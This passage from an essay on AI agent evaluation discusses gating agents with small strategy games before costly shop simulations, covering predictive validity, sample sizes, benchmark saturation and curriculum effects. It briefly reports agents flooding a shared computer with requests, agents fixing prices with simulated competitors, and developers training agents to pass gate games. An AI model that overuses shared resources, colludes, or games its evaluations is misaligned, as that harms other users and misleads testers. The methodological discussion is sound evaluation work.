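The same guide suggests multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor to allow for the difference between simulation and reality. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 2% of runs and the factor is 5, the tester should plan for 10%. If the agent never fails in simulation, this method gives an estimate of zero, whatever the factor. But a hundred runs without a failure are compatible with a true rate of almost 3%, so the tester should multiply that upper limit instead.

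*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar series of gates for new versions of an agent. The new version must first do no worse than the old one on a stored set of tests, then pass stress tests in a sandbox. After that, it either processes real requests while users still get the old version's answers, or serves a small share of users under close monitoring. A fixture game fits easily into the stored set. If the old version beat a predictable opponent in 95% of rounds and the new one beats it in 70%, the developer has reason to look for a fault without having to decide what score an agent needs to run a shop.

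### What a failed game is worth

The argument for a strict gate depends on how well failing the game predicts failing later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 out of 100 agents would fail in the open-ended environment, and that 60% of those 30 fail the game, as do 10% of the other 70. Then 18 + 7 = 25 agents fail the game, and 18 of them, or 72%, would also fail in the environment. Of the 75 that pass the game, 12, or 16%, would fail in the environment. Without the game result, the tester would estimate a 30% risk for each agent.

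If both groups fail the game at the same rate, the risk is 30% for every agent, whether it passes or fails. The table also includes a case between these two, where a quarter of the agents again fail the game but the correlation between the two failures is only 0.14, the average that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez found in people.

| Correlation | Unfit agents that fail the game | Fit agents that fail the game | Risk after a fail | Risk after a pass |
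|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 60% | 10% | 72% | 16% |
| 0.14 | 34% | 21% | 41% | 26% |
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 30% | 30% |

In the middle case, about 15 of the 25 agents that a strict gate rejects would have done the job well. Even in the top row, the gate rejects 7 such agents. It would reject more of them if the test were one that skilled professionals fail, as some poker and soccer players did.

Whether to reject an agent that fails the game also depends on costs. Suppose finding an agent that can do the job is worth $10,000 to a company, and the simulation reliably identifies one. In the top row, an agent that failed the game still has a 28% chance of being fit, so testing it in the simulation is worth 0.28 × $10,000 = $2,800 on average. If the simulation costs $2,000, the company should run it anyway. If it costs $4,000, the gate saves money in the top row but not in the middle row, where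 the agent has a 59% chance of being fit and the simulation is worth $5,900.

Drug companies face a similar problem. They screen very large numbers of molecules with cheap tests and send only a few on to clinical trials. Scannell and Bosley (2016) modeled this process mathematically in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. They call the correlation between a test's results and the eventual outcome its predictive validity. Across much of the range they examined, raising predictive validity by 0.1, for example from 0.4 to 0.5, improved the choice of molecules more than screening ten times as many. Good molecules are rare in their model, so its figures don't apply to a case where 70% of agents are fit. But the model suggests that the speed of small games, which supporters rightly value, can't make up for a weak correlation with performance on the job.

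Adding more games of the same kind doesn't help much either. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of all molecules are good and a tenth pass each test. A company using one test that has a 0.9 correlation with the outcome has to screen 14 molecules for each good one it finds. If it instead uses three tests that all have a 0.6 correlation with the outcome and with one another, it has to screen 70, and more of the molecules it selects are bad. An extra test can even make the selection worse if it closely resembles an earlier test but has little connection with the outcome. A tester who has already used matching pennies should therefore expect little from adding rock-paper-scissors, and more from a task that requires a different skill.

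A strict gate also keeps the tester from learning whether it works. If only agents that pass the game go on to the simulation, the tester can learn that 16% of them fail there, but not whether the rejected agents would have failed 72% of the time or less often than those that passed. Scannell and Bosley point out that drug companies never directly measure most of the correlations they depend on. Testers of AI agents can fix this fairly easily by running some of the rejected agents through the simulation anyway. If 20 of them take it, about 14 should fail in the case shown in the top row of the table, and about 6 in the case shown in the bottom row.

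### How many games a comparison needs

Even a perfectly valid game gives a poor comparison if the tester plays it too few times. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* works out how many games it takes to separate two models 50 points apart on the Elo scale, which chess players use. Ignoring draws, the stronger model should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−50/400)) ≈ 0.57

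which is about 0.072 above an even chance. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the win rate observed over n independent games differs from the true rate by more than ε:

P(error > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The tester wants this chance to be at most 5%, so 2 exp(−2nε²) = 0.05. Solving for n gives

n = ln(40) / (2ε²) = 3.689 / (2 × 0.072²) ≈ 356

An unrounded gap would give 362 games. Hoeffding's inequality assumes very little about the data, so it tends to overestimate the number of games needed. But an ordinary significance test with an 80% chance of detecting this difference would need about 380, so the answer is reasonable. Halving the gap to 25 points raises the requirement to about 1,430 games.

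Pechon-Elkins and Chun played only 10–18 games of each type between each pair of models. With 18 games, the same formula allows an error of 32 percentage points in the win rate. They instead combined each model's games against all its opponents, but the typical standard error of a rating was still 40 points. A difference of 50 points is therefore weak evidence for ranking one model above another.

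At their average cost of about four cents a game, 356 games between one pair of models would cost roughly $15, and 356 for each of the 21 pairs of their seven models would cost about $320. That is affordable, but running a vending simulation 356 times for each pair usually isn't, so games will often be the only tests precise enough to detect a small difference. But repetition improves only what Scannell and Bosley call reliability, meaning that a repeated test gives a similar result. After 356 games, a tester can know quite accurately which model is better at the game without knowing which would run a better shop.

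### What happens to a gate over time

If laboratories start refusing to test agents that fail a set of games, developers will train their agents to pass. Solved games are unusually easy to train on, since a program can score every move. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* attributes agents' strong results in programming partly to a similarly good training signal, since software can check the output and errors show up quickly. Developers have no such signal for long-term planning, where nobody knows the best plan, so training may raise scores in the games much faster than performance in the business.

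Suppose that, after such training, only 20% of the unfit agents and 5% of the others fail the game in the earlier example. A pass then lowers the risk from 30% to 27%, compared with 16% before, so passing provides very little evidence even though the pass mark hasn't changed. But training on games can also improve performance elsewhere, as when practice at Sokoban and Tetris improved models' results in a simulated shop. A tester can find out which has happened by giving the trained agents newly generated games and checking again how those that fail do in the simulation.

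Strong models can also become too good for a game to be a useful test, even without special training. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the top models. Of the 60 widely used language benchmarks it examined, 29 showed high or very high saturation, according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). The rate was 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old, but already 42.9% for those less than two years old. Keeping the test questions private made little difference. Solved games are becoming saturated too. GPT-6 Astra already plays the ones in GENSTRAT almost perfectly.

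Saturation is a serious problem for ranking the best agents, but a smaller one for a gate, which only has to catch bad ones. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that a saturated benchmark may still work as a coarse filter. If an agent fails a game that every recent model passes, something is probably wrong, such as a truncated prompt. But a long run of passes is weak evidence that the agents are fit for anything harder.

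A gate also delays the richer tests, and how much harm that does depends on what they would have found. If Anthropic had first spent two months retraining its agents to randomise properly, it would have discovered two months later than it did that they flood a shared computer with requests, and customers might have discovered it first. Developers now improve models so often that an agent may be out of date by the time it passes.

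Running quick and in-depth tests in parallel avoids most of this delay. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing set of automated evaluations, intended to keep pace with frequent model improvements, alongside expert-led "deep dives".

### When agents learn from the games

The staged strategy resembles a curriculum that moves from easy material to hard. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tried such a curriculum on groups of four language models. The final task was a ten-round public goods game in which each player received 20 tokens a round and the shared pot grew by 60%. After seeing the contributions, players could pay one token to take three from another player.

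Some groups played only this game. Others played simpler games first, and after each one Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson for the players' next prompt. Each condition had about 30 groups.

| Preparation | Average tokens per player |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| A three-round public goods game | 199.0 |
| Three simpler games in random order | 182.0 |
| The same three games, from simple to complex | 153.6 |
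| The same three games, with neutral advice instead of lessons | 251.1 |

The full curriculum reduced earnings by 27.4%. Without punishment, each player would have finished with 200 tokens if no one contributed and 320 if everyone always contributed everything. These groups averaged 153.6, so they lost more through punishment than they gained from the pot.

Madmoun and Lahlou blame "learned pessimism". The curriculum began with three-round prisoner's dilemmas, in which defection is the equilibrium, and the lessons stressed that cooperation fails. One agent then decided to defect from the first round of the ten-round game, citing what it had learned. Among the traces they classified, this kind of reasoning appeared in 62% of those with the full curriculum and fewer than 5% of those with neutral advice, such as "Consider your options carefully".

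The comparison with neutral advice is good evidence that the content of the lessons harmed performance. It doesn't show that the earlier games were harmless, because the models apparently carried nothing from one game to the next except the text in their prompts. Oddly, the groups with neutral advice also did better than those with no preparation, which may mean that even a bland sentence changes how these models play. Madmoun and Lahlou acknowledge that a curriculum that started with coordination games, or used lessons written by people, might have worked. They tested four older models and did no retraining.

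The experiment is about learning, so it doesn't show that testing an agent in games first gives misleading results. Testers normally use a fresh copy of the agent for each test, with no memory of earlier ones. But some agents keep a memory between tasks, and developers may train on test results. An agent that has just learned to defect in a series of short dilemmas might then treat simulated suppliers as enemies, and the tester would mistake this for its usual behavior. Testers should clear an agent's memory between tests, or run some copies through the tests in the opposite order and compare the results.

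### What a result should change

Few game results justify stopping further tests. The clearest reason to stop is a software fault, such as a harness that fails to parse a tenth of the replies, which the tester should fix before running longer tests.

If a game is a small version of an agent's job, playing it badly can also be a reason to keep the agent away from real money. For example, an agent that regularly bids more than an item is worth shouldn't go live in second-price auctions. Its developers can still run it in a simulated market, where they may learn whether it makes the same mistake with realistic goods.

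For most other failures in games with a clear answer, it makes sense to change what the later test looks for. If an agent can't exploit an opponent that always shows heads, the tester can add a competitor to the vending simulation that cuts its prices every Friday. If the agent's choices are predictable, the tester can add a rival that studies its past prices. If its play changes with the layout of the prompt, the tester should run the simulation with at least two layouts. These additions take much less work than separately investigating an unexplained failure, and they provide evidence about whether the game predicted anything. Tilli's proposal to measure agents' properties uses small tests in much the same way.

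Some games, such as repeated dilemmas, have no single right answer. Testers should normally record the results of these games, such as cooperation rates, but not use them to decide which tests the agent takes next. If the agent later agrees on prices with a competitor in the simulation, a tester can check that record and rerun the game with a third player who loses when the other two cooperate.
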